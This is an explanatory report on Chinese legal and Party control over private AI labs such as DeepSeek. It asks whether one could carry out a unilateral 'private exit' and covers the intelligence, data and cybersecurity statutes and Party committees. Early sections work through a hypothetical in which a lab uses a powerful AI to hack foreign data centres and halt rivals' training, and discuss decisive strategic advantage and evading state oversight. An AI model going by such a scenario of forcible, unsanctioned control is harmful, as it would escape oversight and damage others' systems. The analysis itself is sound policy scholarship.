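# Chinese state and Communist Party control over private AI firms, and whether any firm could act alone

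## What a private exit would mean and how the Chinese state reaches a private firm

Private companies build most of China's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. They raise money from investors, compete for customers and engineers, and often publish their work. But the Communist Party directs the government, and officials can inspect, license, fine or close a business with few effective checks. If one of these companies built an AI powerful enough to upset the balance of power between states, the company might well not be the one to decide what to do with it.

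DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 for a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi chatbot. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. Three more private firms matter because of what officials did to them: the payments company Ant Group, the ride-hailing company Didi, and Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks for a user).

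### A company that ends the race by itself

Many writers on AI risk picture a dangerous period that begins when AI could cause a global catastrophe and ends when something makes such a catastrophe very unlikely. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, defines a "theory of victory" as a safe end state and a believable plan for reaching it. One of its three candidates is an "AI leviathan", in which whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, by force or by extraordinarily skilful diplomacy.

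A private exit is a company's version of that step, in which a private lab uses its AI, by its own decision, to end the dangerous period. (A firm, its people or its technology moving out of Chinese jurisdiction is a departure, not an exit.) Suppose a lab in Hangzhou trains a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than any human team or rival model. Without first asking any government, the founder and a few engineers use it to break into the data centres where others train large models, and they halt every training run above a certain size until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

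The older term for this kind of action is "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, deliberately reserves the term for actions that would still make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars does not count, because the research that leads to dangerous AI would continue. A limited AI that prevented all hostile superintelligences from arising would count, even if it did so only temporarily. By this standard, a Chinese lab that only releases an excellent model, or overtakes its American rivals for a year, has not made a private exit.

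To force such an outcome, a lab would probably need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage. He meant technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, so the holder could prevail over all rivals, including states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that the holder could forcibly stop all other AI programmes, which is the use that matters most for a private exit.

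A firm with a decisive strategic advantage could by definition prevail over its own government too, so the Chinese state would have to stop it earlier, while the firm is still gathering chips, training the model and finding out what the model can do. Officials would have months or years to notice if capability grew slowly, but might have only days if it jumped suddenly. The state's chance of stopping the firm therefore depends heavily on how fast capability grows and whether anyone outside the lab can see it growing.

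There is also no good precedent for a private exit. The Convergence Analysis essay describes Bertrand Russell's proposal, made shortly after Hiroshima, that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to impose disarmament on almost everyone else. The US government had an army and still did not take the opportunity. A company starts with no army or territory of its own and operates in territory that a state controls.

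Some people who worry about AI object to the idea of a private exit. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many people and institutions, acting together, could turn humanity onto a safer path with less extreme risk-taking than a single act would involve, though this would take more coordination. The Convergence Analysis essay adds that the AI might pursue bad goals once its makers gave it such power, and that mistakes in its design might become impossible to correct. These objections concern whether anyone should attempt a private exit, not whether a Chinese firm could, and a founder who was unpersuaded might try anyway.

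### Four meanings of "independently"

The claim at issue is that no private Chinese firm could take such a step independently of the state. "Independently" can mean at least four things, and evidence that settles the claim in one sense may be irrelevant to the others.

A firm might act *in secret*, so that officials learn of the plan only from its effects. Whether it could do so depends on what the state can see: who works at the lab, how many chips it runs, and what it has told regulators about its models.

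The lab might act *in open defiance*, refusing officials' orders to stop. Its AI may need days or weeks to do its work, but police can arrest the founder and cut the power in an afternoon.

A private firm might act *after leaving China*, having first moved its people and model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) to another country. The Chinese state would have to act across a border or prevent the departure, and it has been working on prevention. Cheng (2026), in *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*, reported new rules on investment abroad that took effect on July 1, 2026. A firm that did leave would still have to deal with the government of its new country.

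Or the firm might act *with the state's consent*. In that case it has not acted independently, so the claim holds by definition. But consent could mean that senior leaders understand a plan and back it, or only that a mid-level regulator approved a product without grasping what it could do. The second case is close to acting in secret, even though the firm has formal approval.

### What a lab would need

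Acting alone takes more than a clever model. A lab would need five things, in amounts that vary with the route it chose:

1. *Secrecy*, at least until the state could no longer intervene in time. A lab with official consent needs secrecy only from foreigners.
2. *Loyal staff.* Engineers would have to follow the founder against an official order, or at least keep quiet, while they and their families lived within reach of the police. One informer could be enough to end the attempt.
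3. *Chips and money.* Large training runs occupy thousands of specialised processors for weeks, and somebody sells, rents, houses and powers them. Each supplier is a possible witness and a possible point of pressure.
4. *Control of the weights.* Anyone who copies the file has the model, so the lab must keep others from taking it and must also keep its own access.
5. *Freedom to deploy*, meaning servers, electricity and network links good enough for the AI to act on the outside world. Permits matter less. A lab that planned to break into foreign data centres would hardly apply for a licence to do it.

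Open weights, meaning trained model parameters that anyone can download and run, complicate the fourth need. Just Security, using DeepSeek as its example, points out that nobody can withdraw weights once a company has released them. A Chinese lab can therefore publish a model in minutes, and officials who object can punish the lab but cannot undo the release. However, publishing is a poor way to hold a decisive strategic advantage, since every rival receives the same model on the same day. It would serve a private exit only if the model, once everybody had it, did more to protect people than to arm them.

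### The Party and the government

China's Communist Party directs its government, including the cabinet, ministries, courts and legislature. The Party and the government together form the Party-state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), the Party leader at every level, down to small towns, outranks the government counterpart, so a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor. The seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee are China's highest decision-makers and also hold the chief posts elsewhere in the system. The premier, who runs the cabinet (the State Council), is the Party's second-ranking official.

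The Party has 100.3 million members, about 7% of the population. At that average rate, a lab of 200 people would employ 14 members. Membership does not make them informers, but a founder planning something in secret would have to consider that one of them might report it.

A company that objects to an order has few ways to challenge it. The Party's Commission for Political and Legal Affairs, led by a former minister of state security, oversees the Supreme People's Court, the prosecutors, the police and the Ministry of State Security. A lawsuit against a security agency would therefore come before judges who answer to the same Party body as the agency.

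Four agencies matter most to an AI firm. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and public AI services, and it receives the filings that developers must make before they offer a chatbot to the public. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists the CAC and the office of the Party's cyberspace commission as the same body. Official reports in 2018 named Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, as the commission's chair. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, traces the CAC back to the propaganda system. It found that the CAC, unlike ordinary agencies, did not publish its internal structure or budget, and that it had demanded security reviews of overseas share listings before drafting the rule that would authorise them. Someone who reads only the statutes will therefore tend to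 underestimate what the agency can do to a company.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planning body, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade, including technology export controls. In December 2020, the two jointly issued rules for reviewing foreign investment on national security grounds, according to Xinhua's *China releases rules on foreign investment security review* (2020). Article 3 places the review office inside the NDRC and puts both bodies in charge of it, according to Baker McKenzie's translation, *Foreign Investment Security Review Measures* (2021). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the NDRC ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus, a deal worth more than $2 billion.

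The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence service. It spies abroad, but the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens's *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (2025) stresses that its focus has been domestic since its founding in 1983. Its domestic work includes counter-intelligence, political security and some surveillance. Its size is uncertain; Greitens cites an estimate of 800,000 personnel that comes from an unnamed American official. Its chain of command is better documented. Reforms in 2016 and 2017 moved authority over local state security officers from local Party leaders to the ministry's own hierarchy, so a founder on excellent terms with provincial leaders cannot count on them to keep the ministry out. The ministry has also begun to comment publicly on AI. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) reports its warning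 about "relay stations", services that bundle access to many models.

### The offshore holding structure

Many Chinese technology groups have parent companies registered abroad. The listed parents of Alibaba and Baidu, for example, are Cayman Islands companies. Chinese law bars or limits foreign ownership in parts of the internet business, and founders who wanted foreign capital or a New York listing got around these rules with a structure called a variable interest entity.

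Founders and foreign investors hold shares in the offshore parent, which owns a subsidiary in China, usually through Hong Kong. A separate Chinese company holds the licences that foreigners may not hold. Its shareholders on paper are Chinese citizens, often the founders. The subsidiary signs contracts with that company and its shareholders. These contracts pass the profits to the subsidiary as service fees and give it the shareholders' votes and an option to buy their shares if the law ever allows. Investors in New York therefore own shares in a company that has only a contractual claim on the licensed business.

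The offshore arrangement helps a founder because money that the parent holds abroad is harder for Chinese officials to seize. It does little to help a lab act alone, because the lab's engineers, licences and usually its servers are in China, and Chinese courts or officials would handle any dispute over the contracts. Even moving more of the company abroad may not be enough. Manus had closed its Chinese offices, and its parent had re-incorporated in Singapore, before the NDRC intervened.

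### Steering without seizure

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that formal seizure would be the state's last step in controlling a lab that came close to a decisive advantage. Officials already have security reviews, data rules, model registration, state purchasing, control over computing resources and informal instructions, and the essay calls their combined use "state steering". It expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct orders well before any change of ownership. Among the conditions that might push leaders further, it puts first a lab that becomes strategically indispensable while resisting state guidance, which fairly describes a lab on the verge of a private exit.

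The same essay gives the best reason to doubt that the state has total control. The state can't force researchers to do good work, even though it can make them cooperate. A heavily supervised lab may lose its best people and fall behind, so officials have reason to give successful labs some autonomy. It is uncertain how much a founder could do with that autonomy before anyone noticed.

Other governments would probably be no more tolerant of a private exit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests, in its discussion of the United States, that a government may need to centralise advanced AI to keep its monopoly on violence. China differs mainly in already having more of the legal and political means to control private firms.

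Four questions help in judging the state's control over a particular firm. What can the state *learn* about its models, staff and plans, and how soon? What can it *forbid*, such as a product launch, a foreign sale or a trip abroad? What can it *order* the firm to do, including things the founder would refuse if it were safe to do so? And whom can it *replace*? Officials can detain a founder, and a special management share (a small state stake with a board seat or veto) can give them a say inside the company. The answers depend on one another. An order to halt a training run does little if it arrives after the model has finished its work, but a state that learns of the plan early may need only a phone call to stop it.

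## The National Intelligence Law and the other security statutes

An officer who contacts a lab can cite several statutes. The best known abroad is the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). It took effect on June 28, 2017, and the legislature amended it in April 2018. The law was China's first public statute on its intelligence services, and it covers the state security organs, military intelligence and the intelligence arms of the police. Earlier laws already gave officers many of its powers, such as entering premises and questioning staff, but the general duty to help with intelligence work was new.

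### The articles that touch a firm

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires "all organizations and citizens" to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to the law", in the English wording quoted in Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019). They must also keep secret what they know of that work, so a founder who received a request could not lawfully warn investors, customers or the press.

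A private lab is almost certainly an "organisation" under the law. The final text dropped the May 2017 draft's explicit mention of enterprises. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, read this as a concession by the drafters. Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm, and Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, read it as making the term a catch-all that covers every kind of organisation. The disagreement matters little in practice because, as Tanner noted, officers can always approach a company's employees as citizens.

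Article 14 allows the agencies to invoke the duty by seeking "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation", as the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* translates it. Officials "request" the help in that translation and "demand" it in Tanner's, and the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either. The article does not provide for outside review of what is necessary.

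Under Article 16, officers with the right credentials may enter restricted places, question people and "read or collect relevant files, materials or items". At an AI lab, that covers the server room, the engineers and the stored data. Under Article 17, they may also use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment there. When the task is over, they must return what they took, pay the costs and compensate for any losses. Article 17 does not list computing power, but the authority to requisition a building probably extends to the chips inside it.

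Article 28 sets the penalties for obstructing intelligence work. An intelligence agency may recommend that the person's employer discipline them, and the police or state security organs may warn them or detain them for up to fifteen days. Serious cases go to criminal prosecution. The article does not provide for fining the company or revoking its licence, so the penalties fall on the people who work there.

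Moving the parent company abroad may not take a lab out of the law's reach. On Mannheimer Swartling's reading, the law could cover the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese group and Chinese citizens wherever they live. The firm treats a company's nationality as a matter of where it has its headquarters or does most of its business, so a Cayman Islands parent with all its staff in Beijing would look Chinese. It warns that this is a literal reading of an English text under international law, and Chinese officials may read the statute differently. Carlsson adds that people abroad often have family or property in China, which gives the agencies a hold on them whatever their passport. (The 2026 rules on people and technology leaving China deal with the departure itself.)

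### What the other statutes add

*Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide by the large Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes the National Security Law of 2015 as the "overarching" statute of the system. When the law appeared, Hong Kong's secretary for justice played it down as little more than a "declaration of principles", according to The Japan Times' *Beijing's chilling new national security law* (2015). The law is certainly vague, but the text reproduced by China Justice Observer requires citizens and organisations to promptly report clues of activities that endanger state security, give truthful evidence about any they know of, and provide "necessary support and assistance" to the police, state security and the military. An engineer who heard of a plan to act without the state would thus have a legal duty to report it.

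The Counter-Espionage Law prohibits refusal in the plainest terms. Under the 2014 version, as summarised by China Justice Observer (2020), organisations and individuals must honestly provide information or evidence during an espionage investigation and "may not refuse". The legislature widened the definition of espionage in 2023. Under Article 4 of the National People's Congress's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), it includes stealing or illegally providing state secrets or "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security. An engineer who took unreleased model weights to a foreign government could therefore fall under the definition even if nobody had classified them.

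Under Article 18 of the Counter-Terrorism Law, in AppInChina's translation, telecoms operators and internet service providers must give the police and state security organs technical help "such as technical interfaces and decryption" to prevent or investigate terrorism. Mondaq's *China passes counter-terrorism law* reports that the drafters dropped requirements to build such interfaces into systems from the design stage and to keep servers and domestic users' data in China. The law defines terrorism broadly, including the use of destruction to violate property or threaten state organs for political, ideological "or other purposes". A lab that planned to wreck foreign data centres to stop an AI race might well meet this definition, and officers could then tell the lab to decrypt its own files.

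The National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) applies to almost anything on a computer. Article 27 requires firms to run a data security management system, and those with "important data" must designate the people responsible for it, which also gives investigators a contact. Under Article 35, police and state security organs that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must go through an approval procedure, and whoever holds the data must cooperate. DigiChina's *Translation* of the draft law notes that the drafters outlined this procedure without giving details, and the final law leaves those details to other state rules.

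The Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025 and effective January 1, 2026, is the only one of these statutes with a clause on AI. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the new text in full. Article 3 says that cybersecurity work "upholds the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party". It places no specific duty on companies and gives Party officials no power to command them, though an official could cite it to support reading the rest of the law in light of Party policy. In Article 20, the AI clause, the state promises to support research on AI theory and algorithms, build up training data and computing power, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". This is a statement of policy, and a regulator would need some other rule to inspect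 a training run.

The older articles of the Cybersecurity Law do more work:

- Under Article 30, network operators must give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security organs when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes.
- Operators must record what happens on their networks and keep the relevant logs for at least six months (Article 23). A lab's own records could thus show an investigator what it had been doing.
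- Article 29 forbids intrusion into other people's networks and the supply of tools for it. Where the conduct falls short of a crime, the police can detain people for up to fifteen days and fine an organisation up to 1 million yuan (about $147,000). A criminal penalty brings a lifetime ban from key network jobs.
- If officials at provincial level or above find that a network poses a fairly serious security risk, they can summon the head of the firm, which must then take the measures they require (Article 58).
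- With the State Council's approval, officials can restrict network communications in a given region to protect national security (Article 60).

The private exit imagined earlier, in which a Hangzhou lab breaks into foreign data centres, would violate Article 29 immediately. A fine would not deter a founder who had decided to do this. The power to cut off a region's network is a more serious obstacle, because the AI would need that network to reach its targets.

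### The dispute over Article 7

Tanner set out the alarming reading within a month of the law's passage. The Counter-Espionage Law had required people to help stop foreign spies. Tanner argued that the new law moved "from defense to offense" by requiring them to help China gather intelligence of its own. Tanner found no clause that allows a person to refuse, no definition of "intelligence", and no distinction between obstructing an officer and failing to help. The U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) likewise warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist Chinese intelligence services. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, goes further and claims that the Party had announced it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. The law's text does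 not support that claim, because Article 7 contains a general duty to assist and no instruction to steal.

Jeremy Daum, a senior research fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, argues for a narrower reading in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He thinks it "far from clear" that Article 7 was meant to require active participation in gathering or sharing information. The article has no enforcement mechanism, since the law's penalties are for obstruction. People must help only "in accordance with law", which may include the limits in other statutes, such as the personal information law. The best clue to what "intelligence" means is Article 11, which describes information about conduct that endangers China's security or interests and has some foreign involvement. But Daum concedes that a direct request from the security agencies would be hard to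 resist, however one reads Article 7.

Lawyers argued this point most fully in the case of Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, when Western governments were deciding whether to let it build their networks. Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun and gave it to American regulators in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked other lawyers about its claims. Zhong Lun argued that no law empowers officials to demand a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Lester Ross of the law firm WilmerHale called this "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Zhong Lun also cited the law's protection for the "legitimate interests" of businesses, but Yang pointed out that officials routinely ask technology companies for data against those interests. Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons considered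 the claim that the law does not apply outside China a "red herring". He said a company that refuses the state will suffer for it "regardless of what any law says".

Two American law professors also disagreed about Huawei's case. Donald Clarke of George Washington University wrote more than ten pages against the Zhong Lun opinion, while Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that largely supported the company, according to Clarke, who is quoted in the blog post *Huawei*. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reported Clarke's view under a headline that China can still force Huawei to build a backdoor. There were also doubts about the independence of Huawei's legal advice. *Lawfare by proxy*, by Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China, found that one of the Zhong Lun opinion's two authors was a Party member. Huawei had presented a review by the London firm Clifford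 Chance as support, but the review contained a disclaimer that it should not be treated as a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Despite the dispute over the law's wording, there is considerable agreement about its practical effect. Sinopsis held that the law codified common practice and that refusal was nearly impossible regardless of the statute. Six years later, Carlsson reached much the same conclusion, arguing that refusal is difficult because of custom and who holds power, and that the law changed little in practice for Chinese citizens. If they are right, people asking whether a lab could refuse an order spend too much time on Article 7. Even a narrow reading of it would not help the lab, because officials' power does not come from the statute.

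The text is still somewhat useful to the state. If an officer can cite an article, a nervous employee doesn't have to decide whether to help, and a company's lawyers can tell its board that compliance was lawful. Tanner also pointed out that detailed implementing rules, if officials wrote them, would probably give the drafters another chance to tighten the duties, and that officials might keep such rules secret.

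Evidence of how the agencies use these powers is thin. The best-known case predates the 2017 law. In 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo provided information on his emails. In an interview that a reader posted under Schneier's *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance*, Eva Dou, who wrote a book on Huawei, said the company faced security demands from the government as early as the 1990s. She thought Huawei had resisted getting too close to Beijing because its founder feared losing its competitive edge, but that it had to cooperate on national security, as technology companies do everywhere. A US National Security Agency official said that no "smoking gun" was coming on the use of Huawei's equipment for spying, according to CyberScoop's *No 'smoking gun' evidence coming on Huawei, NSA official says*.

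In 2023, officials raided or questioned staff at two foreign firms, the due diligence company Mintz Group and the consultancy Bain, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023). This happened before the wider definition of espionage took effect.

Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request, except by leaving China. Firms may always comply, or the agencies may seldom ask for anything a firm would resist. It is hard to tell which, because the duty of secrecy in Article 7 bars a company that helped from saying so.

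### A request for model weights

Suppose that two state security officers visit a lab in Hangzhou that has just trained a powerful model and not released it. They show their credentials and ask for a copy of the weights. (With a model that the lab had already published they could simply download it.)

Officers seeking a firm's model weights would probably begin with Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law and remind everyone present of the duty of secrecy in Article 7. If the founder hesitated, Article 16 would let them question the engineers and collect relevant files, and model weights are files. The Data Security Law may suit them even better, because it covers all kinds of data and they would not have to show that the weights were related to intelligence. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law would let them ask for an engineer's help in running the model. If they expected a refusal,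 they might instead use Article 15 of the National Intelligence Law, which permits "technical reconnaissance", a term that covers covert methods such as wiretaps, after an internal approval procedure.

The lab could object that a model's weights are not intelligence, which Daum reads Article 11 as limiting to information about harmful conduct with a foreign connection. The officers might reply that foreign spies were after the model, or that their agency needed it to analyse intelligence, which Article 22 encourages the agencies to do by technical means. The lab could also ask whether the request was "necessary" and who had approved it. Pleading trade secrecy would help it little. Article 19 forbids officers to leak trade secrets, and Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law does the same for regulators, but both articles apply only once officials have the weights.

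It is less clear who would hear these objections. Article 27 gives any organisation the right to report or accuse officers who exceed their powers. The authority receiving the complaint must investigate promptly and report the result, and nobody may retaliate. The article does not suspend the officers' request while the complaint is pending, and Tanner thought that companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. As for the courts, a partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang anonymously that China "does not have such a litigation path", and contrasted this with Microsoft's successful appeal against an American demand for data. Any judge who took the case would answer to the same Party commission as the ministry. The officers could also copy the weights in an afternoon, long before anyone ruled on a complaint.

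It is uncertain whether a founder's polite refusal would count as obstruction under Article 28, because the law does not define the word. The Data Security Law avoids this problem by providing for fines on those who refuse to cooperate with a request for data. Fines would not trouble a rich lab much, and fifteen days' detention sounds mild compared with what a criminal court can impose. But if a plan depends on a founder and three or four engineers, detaining them for two weeks at the right moment might end it.

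A lab that handed over a copy of its model could still act alone, because it would keep its own weights and could run them, although it would no longer be the only holder. To stop it, officers would have to seize the machines, cut the connection or detain the staff, and they would first have to know what the lab had or was planning. None of the articles they would cite requires a lab to disclose that it has trained a dangerous model. Model registration covers chatbots offered to the public, so the agencies would have to learn about an unreleased model from informers, suppliers or their own surveillance.

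### Access and direction

Being able to obtain a lab's model weights does not give officers the right to decide what the lab works on next. A state that wanted to use a private lab's AI for its own ends would need the lab's researchers to keep improving the model in a direction officials chose, as well as a copy of it.

The statutes on intelligence, espionage, terrorism and data give officials no such general power. They oblige firms to help with the agencies' own work by answering questions, decrypting files or supplying records. An aggressive official could stretch "technical support", for instance by asking engineers to adapt a model for a particular investigation. The firm would find that no easier to contest than a request for data, but it would still be a single task. Article 12 of the National Intelligence Law allows the agencies to form "cooperative relations" with organisations and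 entrust work to them, which sounds more like a contract than a command. None of these laws lets a security officer appoint a chief scientist, set a research agenda or order a company to train a larger model.

Officials have much clearer legal authority to stop a firm's activities than to compel its research. Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, if they consider a network dangerous, they can demand changes to it, and for some violations they can suspend a business or revoke its licence. A regulator could use such powers to prevent a lab from deploying a model, but not to make its staff develop new technology.

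The exception is the National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010. If China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide on full or partial mobilisation, and the president then issues the order. After that, the authorities can requisition civilian property. The law also has a chapter on military research and production. Firms assigned such work by the state, which could clearly include AI labs, must organise their research and output to meet military orders.

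The condition for mobilisation, a threat to "security", is loose enough that leaders could invoke it over AI. They would have reason not to, because a mobilisation order is public and would show every rival government that China had found something in one of its labs that justified a war footing. Officials who want a lasting say in what a private lab studies have less public ways to get it, some of which begin inside the company.

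## Communist Party committees inside private technology firms

The most visible of these is the Party organisation, a Communist Party cell, branch or committee that members form where they work. The Party comes close to running state-owned firms, but the written rules give its organisations in private firms much less power, so the presence of one does not prove that the Party runs the company. It is also harder to say what happens in a private firm when the organisation's secretary and the founder want different things.

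### When a firm must have one

The constitution of the Communist Party of China (2017) requires a Party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full members. At the national membership rate of about 7%, a company with about 43 employees would have three members. Most labs that could train a leading model are larger than that. A founder could keep the number below three only by turning away Party members who applied for jobs, and officials would probably notice.

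As membership grows, the Party organisation expands from a single branch to a committee with branches beneath it. Members elect its leaders to terms of three to five years, but under Article 31 a higher Party organisation must approve the choice of secretary. A founder can back a friendly executive for secretary, but Party officials outside the company can reject that choice.

The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 1, 2024, adds a legal duty to the Party's own rule. Article 18 provides for Party organisations in companies, as set out in the Party constitution, and requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisations' activities. The law covers only companies formed in China, so a Cayman Islands parent does not have this duty, but the Chinese subsidiary and the licence-holding company, which usually employ the engineers, do.

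Lucas, writing on a personal website, dates the three-member rule to 1925 and the duty on companies to 1993. Motorola's office in Tianjin had a Party organisation about four years after that, and Walmart's in Shenzhen had one about a decade later. Few people would conclude that the Party was running Motorola or Walmart, so a branch at an AI lab is little evidence by itself of who makes the decisions there.

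The Party's published totals also do not show how common these organisations are in private business, because they count those in villages, schools, government offices and army companies as well as in firms of every kind. The Party had 5.43 million primary-level organisations at the end of 2025, 3.4% more than a year earlier, according to Business Today's *China’s CPC Members Grows To 101 Million As Of 2025* (2026).

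### What the organisation may do

The Party has a stronger formal role in state-owned firms than in private ones. Article 170 of the Company Law gives the Party organisation in a "state-invested" company a leading role and requires it to "study and discuss the significant matters" of the business. The Party constitution goes further, providing that the Party committee of a state-owned enterprise shall "discuss and decide on major issues". If a state-owned telecoms company wanted to build a large data centre, its Party committee would normally consider the plan before the board voted on it. Article 170 applies only where the state owns or controls the company, so it would not cover a private lab in which the state held a 1% stake.

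The Party constitution requires Party organisations in private firms to carry out Party policy, "guide and oversee" the firm's compliance with state law, lead the trade union and the Communist Youth League, and promote the firm's healthy development. It does not give them a vote on products, budgets or research, so a Party secretary could not cite it to order a lab's chief scientist to train a different model.

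The Party organisation can make its views heard indirectly through the company's trade union, which it leads. Article 17 of the Company Law requires a company to ask for its union's opinion before it decides on a restructuring, a dissolution or any other major issue in its operations. A private firm that follows the law therefore has to tell people who answer to the Party what it is planning and ask for their opinion, though it need not take their advice.

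The Private Economy Promotion Law (*中华人民共和国民营经济促进法*; Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2025), China's newest law on private business, does not change this division of powers. It took effect on May 20, 2025. Article 2 puts the promotion of private business under Party leadership to ensure its "correct political direction", as translated by The Diplomat (2025). Article 5 says that private firms and the people who run them should support that leadership. Under Article 34, Party organisations are to follow the Party's constitution and internal rules and provide "political guidance" as the firm develops. Local governments have begun to copy the language, and Shanghai Municipality (2026) repeats the Party-leadership clause almost word for word in its own regulations.

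The same law also protects founders, at least on paper. Article 58 forbids any organisation or individual to infringe the "operating autonomy" of private firms, and Article 65 lets a firm appeal or sue over coercive measures by state agencies. A founder could cite Article 58 to an overbearing Party secretary, but this would probably achieve little, because the courts answer to the Party too. NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025) links to a commentary concluding that the legislature left out concrete measures to hold the government to its obligations.

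### What private firms put in their charters

A company can give its Party organisation more power than the law does by writing it into the corporate charter. The best evidence on how many have done so is *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021). In 2015 the Party told state-owned enterprises to give its committees a formal place in their charters, and in 2017 the agency that supervises those enterprises circulated model clauses. The policy was not addressed to private firms, and Lin and Milhaupt could find no official statement from the period they studied that private firms should follow it. Private firms that adopted the clauses therefore did so voluntarily, at least formally.

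Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for charter changes between 2015 and 2018, then checked each apparent adopter by hand. About 90% of the state-owned companies had added Party clauses. Among 2,438 private companies, 143 had done so, or 5.9%. (The paper's breakdown by clause counts 145.) They sorted the clauses into ten types, and the gap between state and private firms is widest where a clause would give the Party real power:

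| Clause in the charter | State-owned adopters | Private adopters | Number of private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% | 143 |
| Follow the Party constitution | 98.9% | 97.2% | 141 |
| Pay for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% | 116 |
| Board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% | 53 |
| Executives and committee members overlap | 58.3% | 25.5% | 37 |
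| Party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% | 33 |
| Party discipline inspection committee | 75.8% | 22.1% | 32 |
| Management consults the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% | 20 |
| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% | 7 |
| Full-time deputy Party secretary | 27.4% | 3.4% | 5 |

Only 53 listed private companies, about 2% of the total, had promised that the board would consult the Party committee first, and only 33 had given the Party formal power to nominate directors and managers. Lin and Milhaupt concluded that most private adopters were signalling loyalty without giving the Party a role in their decisions.

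The firms that volunteered tended to have political connections already. Lin and Milhaupt counted a company as politically connected if its chief executive or any director had held a government or Party post of at least division rank, a middle rank in the bureaucracy. Such a connection raised the probability of adoption by nearly three percentage points, a large increase given that the average probability was under six percent. Connections had little effect on which clauses a firm chose. Direct state shareholding had more effect on that choice, and private companies with larger state shareholdings were more likely to accept the clauses on personnel.

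The 5.9% figure should not be applied directly to today's AI companies, because the data stop in 2018 and the Party has asked more of private firms since. Lin and Milhaupt note that in December 2019 the leadership called on private enterprises for the first time to establish Party committees. Lucas describes later work by Lin that found a surge of private adopters after a 2018 change to the governance code for listed companies. In September 2020 the Party told officials in another document to "guide" private firms towards a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics", according to *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Five years later the same phrase appeared in Article 38 of the Private Economy Promotion Law, which encourages firms that are able to adopt such a system to do so.

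Large private firms in the sample chose clauses much as state-owned firms did, while small ones kept to symbolic clauses. But information technology had one of the lowest adoption rates of any industry, at 16.5% of state and private companies combined, compared with 30% across the whole sample. A large private technology company could reasonably fit either pattern.

Lin and Milhaupt's sample does not include Alibaba and Baidu, which are listed in New York and Hong Kong, or DeepSeek, which is unlisted. The three-member rule still applies to the Chinese operating companies of all three. At the national rate of Party membership, a company with 20,000 employees would have about 1,400 members and would probably need a committee and dozens of branches, while a lab of 200 might have a single branch. A study of corporate charters cannot show who the Party secretary is at any of these companies, or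 whether that person sits in on decisions about models.

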